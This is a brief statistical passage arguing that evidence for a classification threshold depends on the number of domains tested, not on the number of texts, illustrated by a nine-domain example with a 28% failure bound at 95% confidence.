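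The evidence for a threshold depends more on the number of groups, such as domains, than on the number of texts. Suppose a threshold works on nine new domains, each with thousands of texts. Even if the nine are a random sample of the domains where the map will be used, it could still fail on up to 28% of those domains, at 95% confidence.
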